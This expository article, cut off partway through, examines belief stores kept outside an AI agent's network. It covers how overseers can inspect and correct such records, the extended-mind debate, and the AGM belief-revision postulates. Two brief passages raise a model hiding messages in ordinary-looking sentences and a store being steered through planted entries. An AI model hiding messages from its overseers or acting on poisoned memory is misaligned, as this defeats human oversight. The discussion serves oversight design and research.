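# Externalized belief stores and principled belief revision in AI systems under human oversight

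## What a belief store is

An externalized belief store is an explicit record, kept outside an AI system's neural network, of the factual claims the system treats as true. Each claim is an entry with a source, a date, a status and the reasons for accepting it. The idea is older than language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Most current interest in it concerns agents, which are language models that call tools and act over many sessions, and so need some way to carry facts from one session to the next. A store appeals to overseers, the people or institutions that inspect, question or correct such a system, because people can read a record but mostly cannot read the inside of a neural network. It is harder to decide what should happen to the rest of the record when one claim changes, a problem computer scientists and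 logicians have worked on since the 1970s.

### Three places a claim can sit

A language model's factual claims can come from its weights, its context or an external store. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and what the model can state from them alone is its parametric knowledge. The context is the text the model processes while it answers, including instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has pasted in. It lasts only for the session. An external store, which may be a file, a database or a graph, persists after the session, but a program has to copy entries from it into the context before the model can use them.

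*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts agent memory by form into parametric memory, latent memory (in the network's internal states) and token-level memory. A belief store is token-level memory, made of text or symbols that a person can read. The paper also distinguishes agent memory, which changes as the agent works, from retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches passages from a fixed collection of documents before answering.

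*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that an agent's beliefs may be spread across explicit memory, retrieved context, accumulated summaries and the weights. Classical theories of belief revision are harder to apply to such an agent because they start from a single set of sentences.

### Why claims in the weights are hard to oversee

Asking a model what it knows is a poor way to learn what its weights hold. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT how many individual persons it knows, and it replied that it does not "know" any. A systematic crawl of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found about 1.2 million. The crawl asks the model for everything about one subject, in short subject–relation–object statements, then repeats this for each new name in the answers. It cost over $14,000 and produced 100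 million assertions, of which about 75% held up against web search results in a sample. The assertions were also inconsistent with one another. Only 16% of the marriages were listed under both spouses, and when the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to complete 100 of the missing entries, it gave the right name 9% of the time.

A second crawl would also give a different list. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, ran small crawls on three narrow topics, ten times each, with the same model and settings. Two runs on the same topic shared only a third to a half of their entity names exactly. Matching names by meaning raised the overlap to between 58% and 69%, so part of the variation is only in the wording. Well-known entities recurred more reliably. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 had not finished after 96 hours and were still producing new claims about ancient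 Babylon, most of them invented.

A fact also doesn't have a single location in the network. Earlier studies, which *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews, point to the feed-forward layers as a main site of factual storage. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that a model needs to complete a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They fed the other layers signals from a prompt about a different person and checked whether the model still answered "German". Retrieving the answer typically took about six layers in one model and eight in another. In over 80% of cases, a second, deeper set of layers could do the same job. It is unclear whether the models normally use these second routes, but either way it is difficult to read or overwrite a fact at a single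 location.

Tracing a claim to its origin is a separate difficulty. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training data, which requires access to all of that data. A match does not show that the document produced the answer. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) looks for the training examples that influenced an answer, using a model with 8 billion parameters and a training corpus of 160 billion tokens (word fragments). Its method was the best at finding these examples, but ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact. The texts that influenced an answer were often different from those that supported it, although the gap narrowed with larger models and more training.

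Correcting a fact in a model's weights can damage other facts stored there. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on twenty invented facts, one after another, then asked it about the first nineteen. It got 1% of the questions right when each round of training had only repeated the new fact, and 46% when training had used 24 varied examples per fact. The original model, without this training, reached 91% with the relevant fact in its prompt, though the grading was more lenient. In 54 cases the trained model failed every question about a fact, yet in the median case it kept 69% of the boost that training had given to the fact's wording. A model's failure to state an old fact is therefore poor evidence that the fact has gone from its weights.

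Some researchers respond by keeping facts out of the weights. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained models to look facts up in a database. To do this, the researchers excluded the looked-up values from what the models had to learn to predict. *Co-LMLM* (2026) continues that work. Most agents, however, attach a store to a model that already has many facts in its weights.

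### An entry, field by field

An overseer hopes to use a belief store to see what the system holds, trace why it holds it, and correct it with lasting effect. For a correction to last, the wrong claim must not come back in the next session, and conclusions that rested on it must go too. Whether a store can deliver this remains open as long as the model can still answer from its weights instead. But if entries lack the right fields, the store can't meet these hopes however the model behaves. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey, describes memory outside the weights as usually interpretable and updateable, but adds that it depends heavily on how well people build it and retrieve from it.

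Designs differ, but most entries need something like the following.

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence about one subject | "The tank gauge is calibrated" |
| Source | The document, person or sensor behind the claim, with a link to the original | The calibration certificate |
| Dates | When the entry went into the store, and the period for which the claim should hold | Day of entry; the certificate's period of validity |
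| Status | Whether the claim is active, disputed, superseded or withdrawn | Active |
| Reasons | Other entries from which the claim follows | None: it comes straight from the certificate |

*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) adds a confidence level to each derived item. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) also proposes recording what each entry later influenced, which an overseer would need to know to correct the effects of a bad entry.

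The source field shows where a claim came from, but not whether it is true. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) describes an agent memory that keeps the original words of a conversation unaltered and separately stores the claims drawn from them, each with a link back to those words. If a user says something false or sarcastic, the resulting claim still links correctly to what the user said.

The reasons field matters when something a belief depends on stops being true. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates an agent that publishes software and other products and remembers which ones have passed verification. In one history, a library passes because a component it uses passes, and that component passes because the key that signed it is valid. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked, without naming the library. Six sessions after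 that, the user asks the agent to release the library. The agent's memory contains an entry that the library passed, which was true when the entry was written, and the agent publishes the library.

Agents whose memory stored facts separately published 62% of the objects with this kind of upstream fault. Wang and colleagues then added one field, "derived_from", which lists what each verdict rests on. Before the agent reads a verdict, a program follows those links through the whole store and withdraws the verdict if anything it depends on has failed. Unsafe publications fell to 0.3%, with 37% fewer checks than an agent needs if it verifies everything afresh. The program can only follow links that have been recorded, and when the conversation mentioned a dependency in a different session from the verdict, the unsafe rate rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%.

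### From writing to retirement

Hu and colleagues describe the life of a memory as formation, evolution and retrieval. It helps an overseer to split evolution into changing an entry and retiring one, because the two raise different questions.

Writing to a belief store starts with raw material such as a message, a document or a sensor reading. In Eywa, a language model proposes claims from this material, and a program then tests each one. The claim's wording must overlap with the source, and any dates, amounts or identifiers must match. Its subject must appear in the source or among known names, and it must keep any "not" or "maybe" from the source. In one audit, these tests rejected 11 of 132 proposed claims. A claim that passes a system's required checks is called a validated input, though it can still be false.

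Retrieval selects a few entries from the store and places them in the model's context. Joshi separates three failures that look identical from outside: the store may lack the claim, the retrieval program may leave out a claim that the store contains, or the model may receive the claim and still answer wrongly. A log of what the program retrieved lets an overseer tell these apart. *Operative Contexts* makes a related distinction between stored memory and the information that guides an agent's behaviour.

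When a new claim concerns the same subject as an old one, the system has to decide how the two are related. StateGraph, the system presented in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), sorts such pairs into seven classes: consistent, duplicate, update, explicit conflict, implicit invalidation, temporary exception and uncertain. An update means that the old entry was right when it was recorded but the world has since changed, whereas a conflict means that at least one of the two claims was wrong from the start.

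A system usually retires an entry by changing its status and keeping the text. One reason, given in *PACMI* (2026), is that a superseded record is still the correct answer to a question about the past. Another, given in *MoM* (2026), is that a memory that overwrites old values cannot undo a mistaken update. MoM therefore shows the agent one current value per fact but keeps every displaced value and its origin. A system also needs a separate way to erase entries, for instance when a user wants personal data removed. Erasure makes oversight harder because an auditor can no longer examine what was erased.

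### Where the idea comes from

The first work on these problems was practical. Programmers needed procedures for updating databases, and AI researchers in the 1970s wanted programs that could take back a conclusion. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 recorded the reasons for each conclusion so that it could withdraw the conclusion when the reasons failed. In 1983 Ronald Fagin, Jeffrey Ullman and Moshe Vardi asked what an update to a database should mean, and *Notes on "On the semantics of updates in databases"* (1983) highlights their idea of changing the database as little as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) recounts that philosophers were working on rational belief change over the same years, and that Isaac Levi posed many of the problems. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the theory now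 called AGM, after their initials, which sets conditions that any rational change of belief should meet. In *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals (2026) write that the early systems ran but had no general standard of correctness, while AGM supplied a standard that, in the worst case, takes too much computation to apply exactly to a large store.

Agent memory developed largely apart from this theory. Joshi traces it from Generative Agents in 2023, which kept a running stream of observations, through MemGPT, which moved text between the context and an archive as an operating system moves data between memory and disk, to Mem0 and Zep in 2025, which extract facts from conversations and keep them current. In 2026, some systems returned to the older theory. Park (2026), in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, grounds a memory system in formal belief revision, *PACMI* presents its system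 as truth maintenance over natural-language memory, and StateGraph takes its rules for propagating changes from Doyle. Doyle's 1979 system received its dependencies from the program that drew the inferences, whereas StateGraph has to recover them from records of past interactions and can miss some.

### Belief bases, belief sets and the tank

A sentence is a logical consequence of a set of sentences if it cannot be false while all of them are true. In belief revision theory, a belief set is a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. A belief base is a finite set of sentences that are held in their own right, and it does not contain all their consequences. A store on a disk is a belief base. Someone who records "the gauge is calibrated" would not also record "the gauge is calibrated or the moon is made of cheese", although the second sentence follows from the first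 and so belongs to the belief set.

Later calculations all use one small example, a tank with a pressure gauge and a valve. Four claims come from outside:

- **A**: the tank gauge is calibrated (from a certificate).
- **B**: the gauge shows 40 (from telemetry).
- **L**: the operator's log entry of 40 is right.
- **I**: the inspector's report that the pressure is not 40 is right.

Two further sentences can follow from these. Let *p* stand for "the pressure is 40" and *v* for "the valve may be opened". Four rules connect them:

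- **r1**: A and B together imply *p*.
- **r2**: L implies *p*.
- **r3**: *p* implies *v*.
- **r4**: I implies not-*p*.

Each of the four claims can pass every check on its own source. If the rules hold, they cannot all be true.

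## When an entry in the store counts as a belief of the system

A sentence in a file may have no effect on the system that keeps the file. If the tank's store contains "the gauge shows 40", the system does not necessarily believe it, just as people do not necessarily believe what is in the books they own. Philosophers have proposed several conditions under which a written sentence counts as somebody's belief, and these lead to different conclusions about records that a system keeps but seldom reads.

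### Commitment and performance

Isaac Levi distinguished what a person is committed to believe from what the person actually believes. Olsson, in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, counts this distinction among the four cornerstones of Levi's theory of knowledge. In *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, Levi (1999) gives the example of Jones, who fully believes that Bill is Joe's father. Jones would say so if asked, and he would include Joe in a party for all of Bill's children. When Jones learns that Joe is married to Sue, he becomes committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, even if he hasn't worked this out. Working it out doesn't change his commitments, but he then lives up to them better.

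In the tank example, likewise, if the store contains A, B and the rules r1 and r3, the system is committed to *p* (the pressure is 40) and *v* (the valve may be opened), although neither has an entry and the model might answer "I don't know" to both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levi understands a belief set as a list of such commitments, longer than the list of beliefs anyone actually holds.

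For Levi, fully believing a claim also means no longer treating its falsity as a serious possibility. Assigning the claim a probability of 1 is not enough. If someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, the probability that it eventually does is 1, yet it could land tails forever. So a confidence score of 100% would not by itself make an entry a full belief. It would also matter whether the system still allows for the claim being false when it plans.

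Levi's theory is prescriptive. Poor memory or limited computing power may stop a person from meeting his commitments, but he still has them and ought to try to do better. An overseer can likewise use a store as a standard for judging the system's conduct. But a company can declare that its system is committed to every entry in a database that the model never reads. An overseer also needs to predict what the system will do, and Levi himself doubted that models of rational belief predict behaviour well.

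### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) identify beliefs by their role in explaining behaviour. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address, and walks there too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the written address does for him what memory does for her. They then imagine a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inward but who wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, and only the difference between their notebooks can explain why he and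 Otto go to different places.

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's a clear case of belief. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he automatically accepts what he finds, and the information is there because he consciously accepted it earlier. They are unsure whether the fourth is necessary, since a person might acquire a belief subliminally. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark uses only the first three. He concludes that a phone with access to Google fails the test because people don't automatically accept what a search returns.

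A store meets the conditions of constant use and easy access if a program finds the relevant entries and copies them into the model's context before every answer. It may still fail the condition of automatic acceptance, because the model can receive an entry and still answer from its weights. Only experiments can show how often that happens.

Many agents decide when to look something up. Clark and Chalmers discuss a similar case, in which the owner of a Filofax (a paper organizer) sometimes answers "I don't know" without opening it. The contents then count less clearly as the owner's beliefs. An agent might always check the store before it opens a valve, yet answer casual questions about the pressure without checking. Its entries would then be beliefs when it opens the valve, but something weaker in conversation.

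On this account, if an agent writes to a store but never reads it, the entries are not its beliefs, although it may be committed to all of them in Levi's sense. An auditor who read the store would learn which commitments the designers hold the system to, but nothing about what it will do next.

### Objections to the notebook

Clark reports that the most common objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and forms a belief about the street once he has read it. Clark replies that one could equally say that Inga believes only that the address is in her memory. The extra step explains nothing in either case, since Otto uses the notebook as unthinkingly as Inga uses her memory. The objection is stronger for a language model, because its answers can differ depending on whether it believes what an entry says or only that the entry says it. One model states that the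 pressure is 40, while another states that the record gives 40 and then weighs the record against other evidence. The second model treats the entry as testimony, which is often sensible but differs from how Otto uses his notebook.

Other critics point to differences between notebooks and brains. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that ink has meaning only by convention, whereas brain states have it in their own right. Clark answers that people also reason with mental images whose meaning is conventional, such as overlapping circles that stand for sets. Keith Butler objects that the brain always has final control over action. Clark replies that the same test, applied inside the head, would exclude most of the brain, including long-term memory. These disputes matter more for a theory of mind than for an overseer, who mainly needs to know whether an entry guides the system's behavior.

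A more important objection, from Kim Sterelny, is that other people can falsify a notebook, so a sensible user checks what it contains, whereas nobody needs to check their own memory for sabotage. Clark replies that people do not check everything they perceive, and that where they stop checking, the question of an extended mind reopens. This creates a practical problem for a belief store, because the automatic acceptance that makes an entry a belief also lets anyone who can write to the store steer the system. Designers can reduce this problem by checking claims as they enter the store, so that the model can rely on them afterwards. A planted claim that passed those checks would still become one of the system's beliefs. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto believes what a tamperer has written in his notebook, but an overseer would do better to assume that he does, because he will act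 on it.

Daniel Weiskopf's *Patrolling the mind's boundaries* (2008) raises the objection that bears most directly on belief stores. When people learn something new, their related beliefs normally change with it. Someone who hears that the museum has been demolished stops believing that it is on 53rd Street and that its café makes a good latte. Notebook entries don't update this way. If Otto has the address on page 10, recording the demolition on page 20 does not change it. Weiskopf also describes Waldo, who keeps the address in his notebook and the news of the demolition in his head, and never connects the two. Weiskopf argues that it would be odd to credit either man with both beliefs, because no one could predict from them where he will go. The problem grows with the store, because the more a person has written down, the less likely he is to remember a related entry.

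Agents already have Otto's problem, as in Wang and colleagues' case of the library with the revoked key. They also have Waldo's problem whenever the model learns something in conversation that never reaches the store. Weiskopf requires only that the updates happen, and he allows that Waldo could make these updates by going through his notebook page by page each time he wrote something new. People rarely do this, which is why he doubts that extended minds are common. A program can do it after every change, provided someone has specified which other entries a change should affect.

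### Criteria from inside the network

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for what counts as a belief within a language model, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The criteria apply to a pattern in the network's internal activity that a probe can read. A probe is a small separate model that takes this activity as input and outputs whether the network represents a sentence as true.

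Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right about facts the network should have learned. This is not enough on its own, because many other properties correlate with truth in a set of test sentences. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann took probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained to detect true statements and tested them on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

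Coherence requires the readings to be roughly consistent with one another, to stay the same when a sentence is rephrased, and to extend to combinations such as "A and B". Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work for every subject, from cities to arithmetic. Use requires the network to rely on the pattern to produce its output, which researchers can test by altering the pattern. For example, a model might recommend an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers shift its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends a newspaper, they have some evidence that it was using the representation.

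The criteria for counting a pattern inside a network as a belief also apply to an entry in a store. A store meets uniformity by construction, since an auditor reads every entry the same way, whether it is about a valve or a marriage. Coherence is not guaranteed, because entries can conflict, as the four claims about the tank do, and two wordings of one fact can end up with different statuses. A program can enforce consistency only among sentences whose logical relations it can recognize.

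The accuracy of a store's entries depends on their sources, and it matters less than accuracy does for a probe. Herrmann and Levinstein need accuracy to find beliefs in the first place, because a pattern unrelated to truth would be a poor candidate. In a store, the content of each entry is already plain. A false entry can still be a belief, and an overseer most wants to find false beliefs.

The remaining condition is that the system uses the entry, which no file format can guarantee. Entries in a store are easy to read, but they may not affect the system's computation. A probe avoids this doubt because it reads activity that is part of the computation, though that activity is hard to interpret.

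Herrmann and Levinstein looked for beliefs inside the network partly because they thought language models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. Agents that run tools and spend money offer much more behaviour to test. Herrmann and Levinstein left open how a model's beliefs should cohere over time, and suggested the question would matter more for models with persistent memory.

### Records that resemble a belief store

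The sentence "the pressure is 40" could turn up in several places in the same system, and it would mean something different in each.

| Record | What it contains | How it differs from a belief store |
|---|---|---|
| Log | What happened and when | A claim stays in the log after the system has dropped it |
| Chain of thought | Text that a model writes while it works through a problem | It includes guesses that the model goes on to reject |
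| Retrieved document | Somebody else's claims | The system can read it without accepting it |
| Learned world model | Patterns in a network that let it predict how a situation will develop | It has no separate entries to date, trace or withdraw |

The first three can become a belief store if the system uses them as one. An agent that reads its old logs back into context and acts on them is treating them as beliefs, but it has no way to mark which claims it has given up. A learned world model is further from being a belief store, because neither of two proposed approaches to building one produces a list of sentences. Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind and OpenAI were betting that a world model would form by itself inside a network, given enough video, 3D simulation and other data. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, thought it would take a new architecture.

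### What sentences leave out

Some knowledge is tacit, meaning that a person can use it but not state it. A mechanic may hear that a pump is failing but be unable to describe how the sound differs. Levi doubted that any language, formal or natural, can express all the concepts a person can draw on. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* concedes that sentences miss some aspects of belief, but defends sentences as the best general-purpose representation now available.

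Tacit knowledge can sometimes become explicit. The forum post *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* gives the example of a person who imagines walking through a dark forest, feels afraid, and realizes that they expect dangerous animals, which they can then put into words. An agent could likewise imagine a situation and record what it expects to happen. The entry would contain the expectation but not the skill that produced it.

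In the discussion under the post, one participant considers a much more extreme design, in which a language model writes out its whole world model as text and then only plans over it. The participant expects this to fail. Left alone, the text would drift towards wordings and concepts that people can't follow. If the designers forced it to look readable, the model could hide messages in ordinary-looking sentences. If they prevented that as well, the result would be terabytes of interconnected text, and every query would add more. Each small step of reasoning would also take a full run of the language model where a far simpler function would do, and this waste would grow as the world model became more readable. The participant guesses that the design would need orders of magnitude more computing power than the world will soon have.

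Other participants are more hopeful. One suggests writing the world model in a mixture of ordinary language, equations and program code, so that only the knowledge left in the language model would be hard to inspect. Another would use AI tools to help people build a world model they understand, then discard the tools and train a new system that knows the world only through that model. The new system couldn't rely on tacit knowledge from outside the world model, but it would know only what people had managed to build in.

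Nobody in the exchange offers a calculation or an experiment, so the estimate of the work involved is a guess. The argument is also about a store that contains everything the system knows. Recording only the few hundred claims on which a decision about the tank depends takes much less work, but the rest of the system's knowledge stays in the weights, where it can influence the same decision.

### The working definition

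From here on, an entry counts as a belief of the system to the extent that changing it changes what the system says and does. This definition is related to the idea that belief is a disposition to act, which Engel (2005) traces from Alexander Bain and Charles Sanders Peirce to Frank Ramsey and Levi. Otto and his twin illustrate the test, since they differ in one written line and walk to different streets. "Commitment" keeps Levi's meaning, so the system can be committed to an entry that is hardly a belief by this definition.

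The change in behaviour has to fit the change in the entry. If an overseer changes B from "the gauge shows 40" to "the gauge shows 60", the agent should stop citing the gauge as evidence for 40, and if nothing else supports *p*, it should also stop treating the valve as safe to open. If the agent crashed instead, its behaviour would change, but that would not be evidence that the entry was a belief.

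An unchanged answer can also be misleading. If the store also contains L, the operator's log entry of 40, then *p* still follows by r2, and an agent that still reports 40 may be reasoning correctly. The overseer has to suspend L as well before concluding that the agent ignores B. The model may also know a fact from its weights. It will probably name Paris as the capital of France whatever the store contains, in which case the system has the belief but does not depend on the entry for it. Such beliefs are a separate problem for oversight because editing the store cannot change them.

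An agent can also act inconsistently with what it reports. It might report the new reading of 60 and open the valve anyway, and the entry would then be only partly a belief.

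## The AGM postulates for contraction and revision

Suppose the system believes *p*, then accepts an inspector's report that the pressure in the tank is not 40. Some of its other beliefs have to change too. The AGM theory, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson presented in *On the logic of theory change* (1985), sets conditions on such changes and gives a method for constructing changes that meet them. It applies to belief sets, which include everything the system is committed to, not only the entries on its disk.

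In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so adding not-*p* to a belief set that contains *p* would make it contain every sentence in the language, including "the valve may be opened" and "the valve may not be opened". Deleting only *p* doesn't solve the problem, because *p* still follows from A, B and r1. At least one of those three must go too, and logic alone doesn't determine which. Parikh (1999), in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, imagines believing that the country Saturnia is hot and the country Urania is cold, then learning that their climates are very similar. At least one of the two beliefs must go, but the new information doesn't determine which.

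In the formulas below, *K* is a belief set, and *x* and *y* are any sentences. Cn(*X*) is everything that follows from *X*, so Cn(∅) contains only logical truths, such as "the pressure is 40 or it is not". The signs ¬, ∧, ∨, → and ↔ mean "not", "and", "or", "if … then" and "if and only if". The expansion *K* + *x* is everything that follows from *K* and *x* together.

### Giving up a belief

The contraction *K* ÷ *x* is what remains of *K* when the system gives up *x*. AGM has six basic postulates for it.

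| Postulate | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | *K* ÷ *x* = Cn(*K* ÷ *x*) | The result is again a belief set |
| Success | If *x* ∉ Cn(∅), then *x* ∉ *K* ÷ *x* | The system no longer believes *x*, unless *x* is a logical truth |
| Inclusion | *K* ÷ *x* ⊆ *K* | The system gains no new beliefs |
| Vacuity | If *x* ∉ *K*, then *K* ÷ *x* = *K* | If the system did not believe *x*, nothing changes |
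| Extensionality | If *x* ↔ *y* ∈ Cn(∅), then *K* ÷ *x* = *K* ÷ *y* | The wording of *x* makes no difference |
| Recovery | *K* ⊆ (*K* ÷ *x*) + *x* | Adding *x* back restores every original belief |

Some philosophers question even the simpler postulates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to inclusion: people usually stop believing something because they have learned something that contradicts it, and this new information arguably belongs in the resulting set of beliefs.

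Recovery is the only one of the six postulates that limits how much a system may lose when it gives up a belief. Without it, a system could give up *p* by dropping everything except logical truths. Suppose *p* is "the pressure is 40", and the system gives up "the gauge is calibrated" along with it. Recovery requires the system to keep the conditional "if the pressure is 40, the gauge is calibrated", so that restoring *p* also restores the belief about the gauge. Philosophers dispute this postulate more than any other, and it fails for belief bases.

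### Accepting a belief that conflicts with the others

The revision *K* \* *x* adds *x* and removes whatever is needed to keep the result consistent. AGM defines it by the Levi identity, named after Isaac Levi:

*K* \* *x* = (*K* ÷ ¬*x*) + *x*

To revise by *x*, the system first gives up the belief that *x* is false and then adds *x*. To accept the inspector's claim, it contracts by *p* and then expands by ¬*p*. In *General Belief Revision*, Delgrande, Peppas and Woltran also give the Harper identity, which defines contraction in terms of revision: *K* ÷ *x* = *K* ∩ (*K* \* ¬*x*). To give up *p*, the system works out what it would believe if it learned ¬*p* and keeps only the current beliefs that would remain.

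Revision has six basic postulates of its own.

| Postulate | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | *K* \* *x* = Cn(*K* \* *x*) | The result is again a belief set |
| Success | *x* ∈ *K* \* *x* | The system believes the new claim |
| Inclusion | *K* \* *x* ⊆ *K* + *x* | It believes nothing beyond what follows from *K* and *x* together |
| Vacuity | If ¬*x* ∉ *K*, then *K* \* *x* = *K* + *x* | Without a conflict, it adds *x* and loses nothing |
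| Consistency | If *x* is consistent, so is *K* \* *x* | It ends up in contradiction only if the new claim contradicts itself |
| Extensionality | If *x* ↔ *y* ∈ Cn(∅), then *K* \* *x* = *K* \* *y* | The wording of *x* makes no difference |

The success postulate gives every new claim priority over everything the system already believed. It is the most controversial of the six postulates, and some later theories drop it.

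Two supplementary postulates concern claims that arrive together:

- **Superexpansion**: *K* \* (*x* ∧ *y*) ⊆ (*K* \* *x*) + *y*
- **Subexpansion**: if ¬*y* ∉ *K* \* *x*, then (*K* \* *x*) + *y* ⊆ *K* \* (*x* ∧ *y*)

Suppose the inspector reports that the pressure is not 40 and that the pump is noisy. If the system revises its beliefs by the pressure claim and the result does not rule out a noisy pump, then simply adding the pump claim should give the same beliefs as revising by both claims at once.

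Hans Rott showed that, given the basic postulates, the two supplementary postulates are together equivalent to a condition on either-or information. Revising by *x* ∨ *y* must give the same result as revising by *x*, the same result as revising by *y*, or exactly the beliefs those two results share. Suppose a system learns that either the gauge or the log is wrong. It may then believe what it would if it learned that the gauge was wrong, what it would if it learned that the log was wrong, or only what it would believe in both cases. Parikh omits the supplementary postulates from his own list because he finds no strong intuitive reason for them.

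### Building a contraction

The postulates constrain the result of a contraction but do not say how to compute one. Booth and Meyer, in *Belief Change*, describe the standard construction, partial meet contraction, in three steps:

1. Find the remainders, which are the largest subsets of *K* that do not imply *x*. The set of all of them is *K* ⊥ *x*.
2. Apply a selection function, γ, which picks one or more remainders as the best ones to keep. If *x* is a logical truth, there are no remainders and *K* stays as it is.
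3. Take the intersection of the selected remainders: *K* ÷ *x* = ⋂γ(*K* ⊥ *x*).

If the system ranks several remainders equally, it keeps only the beliefs they share.

Suppose that, in a small part of the tank example, the system believes *p* (the pressure is 40) and r3 (if the pressure is 40, the valve may be opened), and therefore also *v* (the valve may be opened). It has no other reason for *v*. When it gives up *p*, there are two remainders. One contains *v* and its consequences, and the other contains *p* ↔ *v* and its consequences. Adding any other original belief to either remainder would make it imply *p* again. The selection function can pick the first remainder, the second, or both.

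| What γ selects | What the system still believes, apart from consequences | Does *v* survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the remainder with *v* | *v* | Yes |
| Only the remainder with *p* ↔ *v* | *p* ↔ *v* | No |
| Both | r3 | No |

All three results meet the six postulates. With the first option, the system loses its only reason for opening the valve but still believes that the valve may be opened. If it then adds ¬*p*, it believes that the pressure is not 40 and that the valve may be opened. These beliefs don't contradict each other, because r3 applies only when the pressure is 40.

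This can happen because a belief set doesn't record the reasons for its beliefs. *p* and r3 together have the same consequences as *p* and *v*, so the two pairs generate the same belief set. That set doesn't show whether the system inferred *v* from the pressure or learned it separately from a maintenance manual. If the system had learned *v* from a manual, keeping it would be right.

### What the representation theorem establishes

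Alchourrón and colleagues (1985) proved that an operation on a belief set is a partial meet contraction if and only if it meets the six basic postulates for contraction. The revisions built from such contractions using the Levi identity are exactly those that meet the six basic postulates for revision. Fouillard, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Revision Theory*, checked the proofs of all the theorems in the 1985 paper with Isabelle, a program that verifies every step of a proof.

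A designer who builds a contraction from any selection function therefore gets all six postulates. The converse is useful to an auditor. An operation that meets the postulates gives the same results as selecting among remainders, even if its code works differently. If it violates even one postulate, no selection function could produce its behaviour.

The theorem does not identify the right selection function. Delgrande and colleagues point out that AGM does not determine a unique way of revising and does not specify how to construct one beyond its constraints. Almeida and Casals similarly object that the theory needs a ranking of beliefs but gives little guidance on how to obtain it from users, data or experts. The theorem also does not show that the postulates are correct. Someone who rejects the recovery postulate has the same reason to reject partial meet contraction on belief sets.

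The proof also assumes that the system's logic includes classical propositional logic, with "not" and "or" in their usual senses. Booth and Meyer note that the result may not hold for weaker logics, and many databases use languages that lack full negation or disjunction. Delgrande and colleagues extended AGM revision to almost any logic by adding one postulate, which is redundant in the classical case. They found that revision and contraction are independent in weaker logics, so a designer cannot derive one from the other.

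### Why neither extreme works

A selection function that always chooses a single remainder gives maxichoice contraction, and one that always chooses all of them gives full meet contraction. Maxichoice seems to best fit the aim of losing as little as possible, while full meet avoids arbitrary choices. Both satisfy the six postulates but lead to absurd revisions.

Full meet contraction keeps only the beliefs that every remainder contains. The system may also hold an unrelated belief *s*, such as "the pump was serviced in May". Because it believes *p*, it is also committed to "*p* or not-*s*", which follows from *p*. Together, *s* and "*p* or not-*s*" imply *p*, so the system cannot keep both when it gives up *p*. Some remainder therefore keeps the disjunction and lacks *s*, which means full meet contraction drops *s*. By the same argument, it removes every belief that does not follow from ¬*p*.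 Once the system adds ¬*p*, it believes only the inspector's claim and its logical consequences.

Maxichoice contraction has the opposite fault. Suppose the system has no belief about whether anyone serviced the pump. It is still committed to "*p* or *s*" and "*p* or ¬*s*", because each follows from *p*. Together they imply *p*, so contraction must remove one, but a remainder is as large as possible and always keeps the other. Adding ¬*p* then implies *s* if the first was kept, or ¬*s* if the second was, so the system gains a belief about the pump from a report about the pressure. In the same way, it gains a belief about every other question the language can express.

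### Entrenchment

A reasonable selection function lies between these extremes, and designers need a principle for choosing one. Peter Gärdenfors proposed ranking individual sentences by how important it is to keep them. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, the basic idea was to give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value, which generally means keeping laws of nature over single facts. In the tank example, a designer might rank r1, the rule about calibrated gauges, above B, a single reading.

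Write *x* ≤ *y* when *x* is at most as entrenched as *y*, and *x* < *y* when it is less entrenched. An entrenchment ordering has to meet five conditions:

- **Transitivity**: if *x* ≤ *y* and *y* ≤ *z*, then *x* ≤ *z*.
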